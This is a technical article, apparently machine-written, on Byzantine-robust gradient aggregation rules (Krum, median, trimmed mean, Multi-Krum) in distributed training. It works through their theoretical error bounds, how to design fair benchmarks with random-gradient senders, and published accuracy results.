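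These rates are much better than those earlier analyses of the median could prove. According to Yin and colleagues, standard techniques only proved that the combined result was about as accurate as a single worker's, even with no Byzantine workers. That guarantee would put the median level with Krum in the table above.

A bound that holds for all possible Byzantine values can be far above the typical error with random senders. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) bounds the trimmed mean's error by noting that any Byzantine value that remains after trimming lies between the smallest and largest honest values. For six Byzantine workers out of 20 with equally distributed data, the bound is 1.75 times the error of the honest average plus 2.25 times the largest honest deviation. With normal noise, this is about 5σ, while the typical error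 with random senders is 0.38σ.

### The robustness coefficient

Another body of theory also drops the assumption that honest gradients follow a common distribution. Allouah and colleagues call a rule F robust with coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any set S of h = n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/h) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average of the vectors in S and the sum runs over S. The set S stands for the honest workers, and the inequality has to hold for every possible choice of them. The right-hand side is κ times the spread of the honest vectors, so a smaller κ is a stronger guarantee. The coefficient also enters the limit on how accurate a whole training run can become, as Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, show.

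Any κ that satisfies the inequality is valid, including a needlessly large one. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest valid κ. They could not compute it exactly for Krum or Multi-Krum, but they proved upper and lower bounds for it.

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this with the same kind of zeros-and-ones example that shows no rule is robust when half the workers are Byzantine. Suppose 14 of 20 workers send 0 and six send 1. If the six are Byzantine, the honest workers' spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the Byzantine workers could instead be six of those that sent 0. The honest average is then 6/14, or 0.43, and the spread is 0.245. The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is 0.184, which is 6/(20 − 12) = 0.75 times the spread.

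Similar examples raise the lower bound for particular rules. In Bareilles and colleagues' example for Krum, nine honest workers send 1, while the other five honest workers and the six Byzantine ones send 0. The zeros are in the majority and have more close neighbours, so Krum returns 0. The honest average is 9/14, so the squared error is 1.8 times the spread. The median of the 20 values is also 0, so the same lower bound applies to the median rule.

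For Multi-Krum, six honest workers send −1, eight honest workers send 0, and the six Byzantine workers send a value just below 1. The Byzantine values mirror the honest outliers but are slightly closer to the centre, so they get slightly better scores. Multi-Krum with m = 14 keeps all six Byzantine values, discards the six honest values of −1, and returns about 0.43, whereas the honest average is −0.43. The squared error is 3.0 times the spread.

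The next table combines these lower bounds with the published upper bounds for six Byzantine workers out of 20. The upper bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum are from Bareilles and colleagues, and the others are from Allouah and colleagues. The last column is our estimate of the same ratio, squared error divided by honest spread, when the six workers send large random gradients.

| Rule | Upper bound on the coefficient | Range for n = 20, f = 6 | Ratio with random gradients |
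|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, m = h | h/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/h) + √(2f/h) + f/h)² | 3.0 to 7.8 | 0 |
| Geometric median | 4 · (h/(n − 2f))² | 1.8 to 12.3 | 0.03 |
| Trimmed mean | 6fh/(n − 2f)² | 0.75 to 7.9 | 0.08 |
| Median | 4 · (h/(n − 2f))² | 1.8 to 12.3 | 0.10 |
| Krum | (1 + √2)² · h/(n − 2f) | 1.8 to 10.2 | 1.0 |

The ratio for Multi-Krum is 0 because the coefficient measures error against the honest average, which Multi-Krum returns exactly. Under random gradients, the difference between Multi-Krum and Krum is therefore as clear as possible. The worst-case bounds do not show which rule has the larger coefficient, because Multi-Krum's range lies entirely within Krum's.

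The two approaches also give different results for how the error depends on m, the number of vectors that Multi-Krum averages. With random gradients, raising m from 1 to 11 cuts the error variance by a factor of 11. For these 20 workers, the upper bound of Bareilles and colleagues stays at 10.2 over that range and starts to fall only at m = 12, so an operator who chose m from this bound alone would see no reason to prefer 11 vectors to one.

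Worst-case theory distinguishes some rules when the share of Byzantine workers is small. With two Byzantine workers out of 20, the trimmed mean has a coefficient of at most 0.84, whereas those of Krum and the median are at least 1.0. As the share approaches zero, so does the bound for the trimmed mean, but Allouah and colleagues proved that the coefficients of Krum, the median and the geometric median never fall below 1/3. For example, suppose nine honest workers send −1 and nine send 1. Two Byzantine workers can then move the median from 0 to 1 by sending 1. This requires the honest values to form two equal groups, which ordinary gradient noise rarely produces.

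With four or more Byzantine workers out of 20, the ranges for the trimmed mean, the median and Krum overlap. Their exact coefficients may still differ, but nobody has computed them, and Bareilles and colleagues list the trimmed mean and both medians as open problems. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) still uses the 2023 bound for the trimmed mean, which is optimal up to a constant factor when the share of Byzantine workers is clearly below one half.

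*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) bounded the error of a rule nearly identical to Multi-Krum, for every m up to n − f, before Bareilles and colleagues presented their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The 2022 bound uses the largest distance between two honest vectors, so a single honest outlier can loosen it considerably. The newer bound uses the average spread, so Multi-Krum can be compared with the other rules on the same scale.

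## Setting up a fair comparison

The predicted errors assume large random gradients and a server that knows f. An experimenter has to choose how large to make the random gradients and whether to give the server f. Published tests differ so much in these and other choices that their rankings are hard to compare. González and colleagues built ByzFL because most results in the field come from custom code with its own assumptions, attacks and measures of success. The choices also depend on one another. For example, the task sets the gradient noise, which determines whether a random gradient counts as large or small.

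### Task, model and number of workers

The task has to be hard enough for noise to slow learning. Otherwise the accuracy curves overlap, and it is unclear whether the rules are equally good or the test is too insensitive to separate them. On the digit task of Xie and colleagues, with six of 20 workers sending random gradients, the robust rules performed almost equally well, although Krum's predicted error variance is 14 times that of Multi-Krum. A harder task or a smaller mini-batch makes the differences larger. All workers should at first draw their examples from the same distribution, because differences between their data also make the honest gradients vary more.

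The experimenter next measures σ, before adding any Byzantine worker. To do this, the experimenter collects several honest gradients at the same parameters, averages the squared distances between pairs, and divides by 2d to get σ². Repeating this early, midway and late in training is worthwhile because the noise changes. Theoretical papers often define σ² as a total over all parameters, as Ruan and colleagues do. In the digit network, that total is 118,282 times the per-parameter σ² used here.

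There are two ways to raise the share of random senders. Xie and colleagues keep n at 20 and replace honest workers with random senders. The sample configuration of González and colleagues keeps ten honest workers and adds one to four Byzantine ones, so n grows from 11 to 14. With n fixed at 14, going from no random senders to four nearly doubles the median's predicted error variance, from 0.112σ² to 0.220σ². Adding four random senders to ten honest workers raises it only from 0.157σ² to 0.220σ². The median degrades faster in the first design, although both end with the same 14 workers, so results from the two designs don't belong on the same chart.

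How the training data is split can have a similar effect. If 20 workers share the data and six of them send random gradients, 30 percent of the examples go unused. ByzFL avoids this by dividing the data among the honest workers only.

### A grid of shares that ends at each rule's limit

With 20 workers, f = 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 is a reasonable grid. The median and trimmed mean can also run at f = 9, but Krum can run there only in the version that Bareilles and colleagues use, which counts n − f − 1 neighbours. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* explains that the original version leaves out one more neighbour for safety.

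Other rules tolerate fewer Byzantine workers. *Aggregators*, a documentation page for the Krum software library, lists a minimum of 4f + 3 workers for Bulyan, a later and stricter rule than Krum, to tolerate f Byzantine workers. With 20 workers, Bulyan's curve therefore has to end at four Byzantine workers. If a curve continues past a rule's limit, a sudden drop at the last point may only mean that the rule's conditions no longer hold.

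The limit can also be lower when workers hold different data. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) recall that no algorithm has a useful worst-case guarantee once f/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²), where B² measures how fast the spread of the honest workers' true gradients grows with the squared length of their average. If B² is 1, the limit is one third, or at most six workers out of 20.

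The point at f = 0 shows how much a rule hurts training when no workers are faulty. Krum was among the slowest rules in Xie and colleagues' fault-free runs, so a chart that starts at 10 percent faulty workers would make Krum's ordinary noise look like damage from random gradients.

### Random gradients smaller than the honest noise

Large random gradients are easy to recognise because they lie far from everything else. Small ones lie closer to the honest vectors than the honest vectors lie to each other. When the true gradient is small beside the noise, the squared distance is still about 2dσ² between two honest vectors and d(σ² + s²) between an honest and a random one, and it is about 2ds² between two random vectors. If s is below σ, every vector is closer to the random vectors than to the honest ones. The n − f − 2 nearest neighbours of an honest vector then include all f random vectors,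 and the rest are honest. Its Krum score is

f · d(σ² + s²) + (n − 2f − 2) · 2dσ².

A random vector has the other f − 1 random vectors as its nearest neighbours, followed by n − 2f − 1 honest ones. Its score is

(f − 1) · 2ds² + (n − 2f − 1) · d(σ² + s²).

Subtracting the second score from the first leaves

d(n − f − 3)(σ² − s²),

which is positive whenever s is less than σ. Krum therefore prefers the random vectors. With six senders out of 20 and s equal to half of σ, an honest vector scores about 19.5dσ² and a random one about 11.3dσ². In the digit network these scores vary by well under 1 percent from one vector to the next, so Krum chooses noise in practically every round. Once s is more than about 1 percent above σ, it chooses an honest vector just as reliably.

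The true gradient also matters, because it separates the honest vectors from the random ones. Let g be the true gradient. If its length is included in the distances, Krum chooses noise as long as

‖g‖² < (n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1) · d(σ² − s²).

For 20 workers, the fraction in front is 1.1 with two random senders, 2.4 with six and 5.7 with eight. Early in training, the gradient may be long enough for Krum to select honest vectors. As the model improves and the gradient shrinks, Krum starts selecting random vectors instead, so accuracy should rise at first and then level off too early. It should level off sooner with more random senders.

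This is consistent with the proof that Krum is robust. Xie and colleagues' version of the theorem requires ‖g‖ to exceed η√d·σ, where η is 14.4 for six Byzantine workers out of 20. Krum chooses small random vectors only when ‖g‖ is below about 1.6√d·σ. This behavior also cannot be detected from the robustness coefficient, because a short vector of pure noise lies well within the spread of the honest gradients and so counts as a small error.

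Missing workers have the same effect if the server replaces their vectors with zeros, which is equivalent to receiving random gradients with s = 0. If the noise in an honest gradient is longer than the true gradient, even one missing worker out of 20 is enough to make Krum return the zero vector, so the model does not change in that round.

### The median and the average under small random gradients

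Tiny random values also pull the median to zero. Suppose six of 20 workers send values close to zero and the 14 honest values for a parameter are equally likely to be positive or negative. The median is the average of the tenth and eleventh values in sorted order. Both are among the six tiny ones whenever between five and nine of the honest values are negative, which happens with probability

(2,002 + 3,003 + 3,432 + 3,003 + 2,002) / 16,384 = 0.82.

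The median is practically zero for 82 percent of parameters. That share is 18.5 percent with two workers sending random gradients, 55 percent with four and 96 percent with eight.

A zero is harmless in itself, but the update loses most of the true gradient. The next table gives the average fraction of the true gradient that each rule passes on when six of 20 workers send random gradients. The values are calculated, not measured, and assume that the true gradient is small relative to the noise and that Multi-Krum uses m = 14.

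| Rule | s far below σ | s equal to σ | s far above σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70, buried in noise |
| Multi-Krum | 0.57 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Median | 0.12 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Krum | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |

Multi-Krum keeps all six tiny vectors and eight honest ones, so its average retains 8/14, or 0.57, of the true gradient. The trimmed mean keeps eight values per parameter, of which more than five are typically tiny. When s equals σ, no rule can distinguish the random vectors from the honest ones by their spread, so 14/20 of the true gradient remains in every case.

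When s is small, the random gradients add almost no noise to the plain average and only scale it by h/n, which a higher learning rate corrects. The plain average therefore goes from worst to best as s shrinks. A comparison should always include it under the same random gradients as the other rules. If it matches or beats the robust rules, the random gradients are too small to test protection against outliers.

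The threshold depends on the batch size, because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. If σ is 0.006 at a batch size of 32, it is 0.003 at 128 and 0.0015 at 512. Random gradients with s = 0.002 are below the noise at the first two batch sizes and above it at the third, so Krum could go from useless to reliable against the same attack. A comparison should therefore report s/σ as well as s. Testing at ratios of 0.1, 1 and 10, and at one very large scale, covers all three columns of the table.

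Real noise also varies across parameters. Krum compares total distances, so its relevant σ is the root mean square over all parameters. The median works on each parameter separately, so the same s may be too small for some parameters and large for others.

### Scales in papers and software

*Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 200 for its tests with 50 workers, the last being the scale that Xie and colleagues used. But for one set of experiments it gives a variance of 200, which would make s about 14. Some runs also used a mean of −10⁸, which puts every Byzantine value below the honest ones in every parameter, so the median shifts in the same direction each round, as it does with coordinated senders.

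Wu and colleagues report that Krum was the best rule against distant random vectors but hardly converged when the vectors resembled honest ones. This pattern agrees with the derivation above, though the scales may not. If an honest gradient in the digit network has a length of 2, σ cannot be much above 0.006, so even s = 0.1 is far larger than σ. Their network was different, however. Their highest f, 24 out of 50, is also one above the original Krum's limit, which may have contributed to the poor convergence.

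Software defaults vary as much. ByzFL's *Gaussian* defaults to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. FLTest, another testing tool, defaults to 0.1, according to SEED-VT's *Attacks*. Both scales are absolute and independent of the honest gradients. FedProc's *Attacks* describes a relative scale, which ties the noise to the norm of the parameter it replaces. A user who accepts the defaults can therefore run three different tests under nearly the same name.

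Some experiments add noise to the honest gradient instead of replacing it. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) models a Byzantine worker that adds Gaussian noise to its honest update with a certain probability in each round. The noisy vector has a variance of σ² + s² per parameter, so it is further from the honest vectors than they are from each other, however small s is. Krum therefore doesn't favor it, and when s is small, the sender behaves almost like an honest worker. Results for added noise are therefore weak evidence about noise that replaces the gradient.

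### Running the test in ByzFL

ByzFL is a free Python library from EPFL in Lausanne and Inria in Rennes. It includes the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, mean-around-median, geometric median and Multi-Krum, and a set of attacks. One configuration file specifies the data, model, rules, attacks and values of f, and the library runs every combination and plots the results.

The sample file needs several changes to test random gradients. It selects federated averaging, in which workers train for several steps before sending an update, but the test needs distributed gradient descent. It also applies momentum of 0.9, which reduces the noise in what honest workers send and shifts the scale threshold. The Gaussian attack needs to replace all the crafted attacks in the file, because the library's summary chart shows the worst result across all listed attacks.

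A less visible problem is that ByzFL's random senders are not independent. The ByzFL source code draws one attack vector per round and returns f copies of it, and the examples in ByzFL's *Byzantine Client* show the same behaviour for another attack. For a crafted gradient this is reasonable. For random gradients it creates a tight cluster of f identical vectors, with three consequences:

- In each parameter, all f values lie on the same side of the honest ones when s is large. With six copies among 20 workers, the median's error variance rises from 0.16σ² to about 0.4σ², and the trimmed mean's from 0.14σ² to about 0.5σ². The trimmed mean is then behind the median instead of ahead of it.
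- The noise in the plain average is fs/n instead of √f·s/n, which is 2.4 times as large for six senders.
- The copies are at distance zero from each other, so their Krum scores fall. The original Krum with a small true gradient chooses noise as long as s²/σ² is below (n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1). With six copies among 20 workers, that means up to s = 1.56σ, and with eight copies up to 2.4σ.

Calling the attack f times, once per sender, gives independent vectors.

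The sample file clips every worker's vector to a length of at most 2 before aggregation. In the digit network, a random vector with s = 1 has a length of about 344, so clipping reduces its scale to about 0.006. If six identical copies of the clipped vector arrive and the noise in an honest gradient is longer than about 1.3, Krum chooses the copies. The first comparison should therefore run without clipping, and clipping should be tested as a separate condition.

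### The value of f given to each rule

The server should first receive the true f at every share. This shows what each rule can do, but it favours the rules that use f. At f = 0, the trimmed mean, the mean-around-median and Multi-Krum with m = n − f are identical to the plain average, so their curves start at the baseline, while the median and Krum start below it.

A second set of runs should therefore give the server one fixed value, such as f = 8, whatever share of workers sends random gradients. This is closer to real use, where an operator prepares for a certain number of faults. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum then start lower, and their curves become flatter. Xie and colleagues gave their rules f = 8 in a test with randomly corrupted entries, and the median slightly outperformed the mean-around-median, which they attribute to the inaccurate f.

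Default settings can produce a wrong f, the assumed number of malicious workers, without an error message. The default is 0 in both Flower's *Krum* and ByzFL's *Meamed* (mean-around-median). With this setting, mean-around-median fails along with the plain average, but Krum usually still works if the random gradients are large, so the error may go unnoticed. Multi-Krum in Blades, another benchmark, averages one vector by default, which makes it plain Krum (*Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*). Two curves that coincide exactly suggest such a setting.

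### A separate learning rate for each rule

Xie and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rule, 0.1 for digits and 0.0005 for photographs, and the ByzFL sample file also sets a single rate. Sharing a rate favours whichever rule it suits. In the equal-curvature model used earlier for the plain average, the best learning rate is proportional to 1/(1 + R), where R is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the useful gradient.

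Suppose the noise in one honest gradient has 20 times the squared length of the true gradient. If six of 20 workers send large random gradients, R is 1.4 for the average of the honest workers, 3.2 for the median and 20 for Krum. Krum's best learning rate is about nine times lower than the honest average's, and the median's is 1.7 times lower. At the honest average's best rate, Krum's steps would overshoot so far that the loss would rise. Its accuracy curve would jitter or level off early, but at a lower rate Krum would learn slowly and steadily.

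When the random gradients are small, the median passes on only 12 percent of the true gradient, so it needs a higher learning rate than the plain average. If both use the same rate, the median looks slower than it has to be.

Five learning rates from 0.003 to 0.3, each about three times the last, are a reasonable start. If the best rate is at either end, the range needs extending. Rates should be compared on examples held out from the training set, because choosing by test accuracy inflates the final result. With five rules, five shares and five rates, tuning takes 125 runs for each random scale, which requires little compute for a digit network. For larger models, tuning at only two shares and using the rate from the nearer one for the others avoids most of these runs.

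### Repeated seeds and the honest baseline

A seed determines the starting parameters, the mini-batches and the random gradients. Xie and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with the same set of seeds for all rules, while the ByzFL sample file uses three seeds. If the accuracy of single runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the difference between two rules has a standard error of 0.41 points with three seeds and 0.22 with ten, assuming independent runs. Using the same seeds for every rule can reduce this further, because a seed that raises or lowers one rule's accuracy tends to do the same to the other's. With too few seeds, the curves cross between one share of random workers and the next in ways that a repeat would not reproduce.

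A chart should show the individual runs or their range as well as the average. If nine runs reach 97 percent accuracy and one collapses to 10 percent, the average is about 88 percent, and a reader who sees only that figure could mistake a rare total failure for a moderate loss of accuracy in every run.

The baseline averages only the honest workers' gradients, as a server would if it knew which workers were sending random ones. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether low accuracy comes from the aggregation rule, a poor learning rate or too few rounds. The baseline needs its own tuned learning rate and must use the same h honest workers as the rule it is compared with. If six of 20 workers send random gradients, the baseline averages the other 14 and has an error variance of σ²/14. A fault-free run with all 20 workers has an error variance of σ²/20, so using it as the baseline would count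 the loss of six honest gradients against the rule, even though no rule could recover them.

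## Test accuracy as the share of random senders grows

A handful of studies report accuracy under random gradients, each at one or a few shares of random senders, so the curve has to be pieced together. Those from 2018 to 2021 used small networks and are mainly of historical interest. Many recent papers have replaced random gradients with harder tests. Ruan and colleagues have Byzantine workers send their honest gradient with its sign reversed. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) compares Krum, the median and the geometric median under three attacks, none of them random. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) tests 200 workers under five attacks, also without random gradients, with attacker shares from 10 to 40 percent.

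### No random senders

In *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, each holding 2,500 images. They ran 20,000 rounds and averaged the results of ten trials. No worker was faulty, but the robust rules were set to tolerate four faulty workers (f = 4). Every robust rule ended up less accurate than plain averaging. The median and Krum lost the most accuracy, while the trimmed mean and Bulyan lost very little.

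The predicted error variances explain most of this order. With no faults and f set to 4, the trimmed mean has an error variance of 0.057σ², close to the plain average's 0.050σ². The median has about 0.08σ² and Krum about 1σ². The median's error variance is about 13 times smaller than Krum's, so noise alone does not explain why the two were grouped together. A possible cause is skewed gradients, which bias the median but not the trimmed mean.

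In the fault-free runs of Xie and colleagues, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and the mean-around-median matched the plain average, and the median was slightly slower.

*FedGreed* (2025), a more recent federated-learning paper, reports much larger accuracy losses for Krum. Across 18 results per rule without any attack, Krum scored between 6 and 66 percentage points below the plain average, including one case where it scored 33.1 percent and the average scored 97.4 percent. The median was never more than about 6 points below the average, and the trimmed mean never more than about 3. Multi-Krum stayed within about 1.5 points of the average in 17 of the 18 cases. In the other, it scored 50.4 percent and the average scored 98.3 percent.

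Gradient noise alone is unlikely to have lowered Krum's accuracy by 60 points. Differences between the workers' data are a more likely cause, because the server uses only one worker's gradient per round, and that gradient mainly reflects that worker's examples.

### 10 and 20 percent

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* compares the trimmed mean with the median at both shares. Its model is a linear classifier, much simpler than a neural network, with four classes and 50 input features, only five of which matter for each class. The 30,000 training examples are artificial, so the true coefficients are known, and the paper measures how far the estimated coefficients are from them.

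The random gradients in this test are large. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, a gradient averaged over 100 examples has noise of at most about 0.1 per parameter, while the random entries have a standard deviation of about 3.2. Under both rules, the error fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and the two curves stayed close together. The remaining error was larger when there were Byzantine workers or when each worker had fewer examples.

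The paper also tests the rules on Connect-4, a set of 67,557 board positions with three possible outcomes. Two of the ten workers were Byzantine, and the results are averages over 20 repeats. The paper does not specify which of its three attacks it used here. One sends random gradients, and the other two reverse signs.

| Method | Test accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| First machine's data only | 66.8% | 0.772 |
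| Plain average | 26.8% | 20.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1% | 0.628 |
| Median | 75.1% | 0.636 |
| All data on one machine | 74.5% | 0.631 |

The accuracies of the trimmed mean and the median differ by 0.05 points, less than one standard error. The trimmed mean has a slightly lower log loss, which is better because log loss penalises confident wrong predictions. If the attack used random gradients, this fits the predicted error variances for two random senders out of ten, which are 0.21σ² for the trimmed mean and 0.25σ² for the median.

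The training method also makes the two rules look more alike. The server is one of the ten machines and fits the model to its own data, using the combined gradient only as a correction, so it starts from a usable model. A server without data depends entirely on what the workers send.

The paper's error bound indicates how quickly error can grow with the share of Byzantine workers, α. If the server trims exactly α from each end, the part of the bound due to Byzantine workers is proportional to 3α/(1 − 2α), which is 0.375 at a share of 10 percent, 1 at 20 percent, 2.25 at 30 percent and 6 at 40 percent. The bound covers the worst case, so random gradients should do less damage than it allows. The bound also grows if the same data are divided among more workers, because each honest gradient is then computed from fewer examples. On Connect-4, accuracy fell moderately when the number of workers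 rose from 10 to 20 or the Byzantine share from 20 to 30 percent.

Yang and colleagues also ran their CIFAR-10 test with four Byzantine workers out of 20. These workers drew every entry of their vectors uniformly between 0 and 20 in even-numbered rounds, and between 0 and 0.00001 in odd-numbered rounds. The plain average failed completely. The median lost the most accuracy of the robust rules, followed by the trimmed mean and Krum, while Bulyan was among the most stable. These results are weak evidence about random gradients as defined here, because the Byzantine vectors did not have a mean of zero.

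In the even rounds, nearly all the Byzantine values were above the honest ones. With normal noise, this shifts every parameter's median upwards by about 0.32σ and its trimmed mean by about 0.42σ. Krum still picks an honest vector, which is noisy but unbiased. In the odd rounds, the Byzantine vectors were almost zero, and Krum selects one of them whenever the squared length of the true gradient is below about 1.5dσ². This means Krum could make almost no progress in up to half the rounds, but the model would not drift in one direction. This may be why Krum lost less accuracy than the median and the trimmed mean.

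### 30 percent

In their test with six random senders out of 20 and s = 200, Xie and colleagues trained the digit network for 500 rounds with a mini-batch of 32, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 rounds with a mini-batch of 128. They present the accuracies as curves:

- The plain average failed.
- The geometric median and the mean-around-median performed as if there were no faults.
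- Multi-Krum and the median were slightly slower.
- Krum and the medoid were the worst, but the gaps between all the robust rules were tiny.

The medoid is the received vector with the smallest total distance to all the others. Like Krum, it returns a single worker's gradient, so the two are about equally noisy. It has no guarantee against Byzantine workers. Xie and colleagues attribute its success to the weakness of the attack.

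Only Multi-Krum ranks differently from the predictions, which put it level with the mean-around-median and ahead of the geometric median. The prediction assumes it averages all 14 honest vectors, but Xie and colleagues do not say how many they averaged. The proof for their repeated version allows at most five when f = 6, and averaging five would give an error variance of 0.20σ², slightly worse than the median's 0.16σ².

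The gaps are small because the digit task is easy. Over 500 rounds, Krum used the gradients of only 16,000 examples, about a quarter of the training set, while averaging the 14 honest workers' gradients would have used 224,000. Krum still finished only slightly behind, so we can learn little about the other rules from this test. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, where Krum used 512,000 examples, or about ten passes through the data. An answer there counted as correct if any of three guesses was right, so random guessing would score 30 percent.

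A newer paper, *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026), reports exact accuracies at the same share of random senders. Al-Masri trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds with ten workers, three of which replaced their updates with large Gaussian noise. The workers' data differed, and each worker passed through its own data twice per round before sending an update. Multi-Krum received the true number of random senders, f = 3.

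| Rule | Final accuracy (five seeds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 72.6% | 2.1 |
| Geometric median | 72.6% | 2.4 |
| Median | 71.3% | 2.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.6% | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 9.4% | 1.6 |

The median's 1.3-point deficit is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. Al-Masri's own rule, which gives less weight to updates far from the median, scored between 72.4 and 72.8 percent, level with Multi-Krum and the geometric median.

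The trimmed mean's collapse is surprising, because a server that trims three values from each end removes all three random ones. Al-Masri attributes it to large updates that dominate the trimmed average, but trimming too few values would also explain it. The paper does not state the trimming level. The experiment ran in Flower, which by default trims 20% of the values at each end, or two out of ten. With that setting, one random value would remain among the six that the server averages whenever all three land on the same side of the honest ones. This would happen in a quarter of the parameters, which is enough to ruin the model.

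With the same default and only two random senders, the server would have removed every random value. A chart would then show the trimmed mean working at 20 percent and failing completely at 30 percent, although the rule is the same at both shares. With hundreds of workers, the random values would split more evenly between the two sides, so the trimmed mean would fail closer to 40 percent. Before concluding that the trimmed mean has failed, an experimenter should check that the number of values trimmed at each end is at least f.

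### Random corruption spread across all workers

The share of faulty workers can also be a misleading measure of how many values are wrong. In one test by Xie and colleagues, the attacker flipped four bits in one of the 20 values received for each of the first 1,000 parameters. Only 5 percent of the values for each of these parameters were wrong, but the errors could appear in every worker's gradient. Training still worked with the median and the mean-around-median but failed with all the other rules.

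A second test divided the parameters equally among 20 servers. The attacker chose one server and multiplied each value arriving there by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05 percent. In the digit network, that server handles about 5,900 parameters, so each worker has a 5 percent chance of getting all its values through intact. In a typical round, about 19 of the 20 workers have at least one value corrupted, but only about 59 of the 2.4 million values sent are wrong. Krum and Multi-Krum failed whatever value of f they were given, while the median and the mean-around-median withstood the attack.

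The mean-around-median also failed when the server assumed too small a value of f, such as 2. With f = 2, it averages 18 of the 20 values, so three corrupted values for the same parameter are enough to break it. This happens in about one round in 1,200, so a run of 500 rounds has about a 34 percent chance of it happening at least once, and once is enough to destroy the model. When faults occur at random, f has to cover the worst round of the run, which can be much worse than a typical round.

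Xie and colleagues recommended the median for most applications, partly because it does not need f.

### 40 to 48 percent

Wu and colleagues tested the highest shares, with 20, 22 and 24 random senders among 50 workers. They compared their own rule, ParSGD, with the plain average, the median and Krum. For each parameter, ParSGD averages the median and the f values closest to it. All runs used a convolutional network, a learning rate of 0.05 and a mini-batch of 100.

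Krum's results differed sharply between the two tasks. Wu and colleagues call Krum "the best solution" on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, every rule except the plain average tolerated shares of random senders below 30 percent. At 40 percent and above, only the median and ParSGD converged properly, and Krum hardly converged at all.

If the paper states the scale of the random gradients correctly, that scale cannot explain this failure. With a mean of zero and s at about 14, as in the CIFAR-10 test, Krum would select the random vectors only if the gradient noise σ were larger than s. A single honest gradient would then move each parameter by about 0.7 per round at this learning rate, and no rule that uses one worker's gradient could train the network, even without faults.

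Krum's limit on f does not explain its poor results either, because Krum also did badly with 20 and 22 random senders, and only the run with 24 exceeds the limit. Even with 24, Krum scores each vector on its 24 nearest neighbours, and each honest worker has 25 honest neighbours. Large independent random vectors have no close neighbours, so Krum should still return an honest gradient.

The mean of the random gradients helps explain why Krum could beat the median on digits. In the runs with a mean of −10⁸ and 24 random senders, the median of the 50 values is the average of the two lowest honest values. The next table gives the errors predicted when the noise in the honest gradients is normally distributed.

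| Random senders among 50 | Share | Median's typical error, mean 0 | Median's bias, mean −10⁸ | Krum's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 0.30σ | 1.0σ | about 1σ |
| 22 | 44% | 0.32σ | 1.2σ | about 1σ |
| 24 | 48% | 0.34σ | 1.8σ | about 1σ |

The median should be clearly better than Krum when the random gradients have a mean of zero, but a large shift in that mean can make Krum better. At a mean of −10⁸, the median's error is at least as large as Krum's and points in the same direction every round, while Krum's errors vary between rounds and partly cancel.

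The shift also makes the senders' vectors identical when numbers are stored in single precision, as they usually are in neural networks. Neighbouring single-precision values near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so rounding removes variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 1. With 24 identical vectors among 50, Krum scores each copy on its 24 nearest neighbours, which are the 23 other copies at distance zero and one honest vector. The honest vector is so far away that Krum rejects the copies. With 25 copies, the server would count only 23 neighbours, so every copy would score zero and Krum would return one of them.

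Krum's poor convergence on CIFAR-10 remains unexplained. Wu and colleagues describe the random gradients as "pretending" to be correct, which does not fit a standard deviation of 14. The results would make sense if the scale of the random gradients, s, was slightly below σ. With s at half of σ and 24 random senders, Krum returns noise in nearly every round, but the median still passes on about 35 percent of the true gradient. Krum would also get worse as the share of random senders rises. Because the actual scale is unknown, this experiment is weak evidence against Krum at high shares.

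### Half and above

When half or more of the workers are Byzantine, no rule that uses only the received vectors can guarantee a good result. If the honest and Byzantine groups are the same size, the honest one cannot be identified from the vectors alone. If the Byzantine group is larger, a rule that follows the majority follows the wrong group.

Independent random gradients do not cluster together, so some aggregation rules should still work when more than half of the workers send them. The following results are calculations for 20 workers and large random gradients, not measurements.

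The median starts to fail when half the workers send random gradients. With nine random senders, the middle of the sorted list always lies within the range of the honest values. With ten, all the random values fall on the same side of the honest ones in 0.2 percent of parameters, and the median then includes one random value. In the digit network, this affects about 230 parameters per round. At s = 200 and a learning rate of 0.1, each of them changes by about 1, more than ten times a typical starting value. The affected share rises to 3.9 percent with 12 random senders and 18 percent with 14. The trimmed mean cannot run with ten random senders, because removing ten values from each end leaves nothing to average.

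Krum can tolerate a much larger share of random senders if f is set to their true number. It scores each vector using its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which equals h − 2, where h is the number of honest workers. Every honest worker has h − 1 other honest workers nearby, so the honest vectors keep the lowest scores as long as there are at least three of them. With 20 workers, that allows up to 17 random senders. Multi-Krum with m = h would still average exactly the honest vectors.

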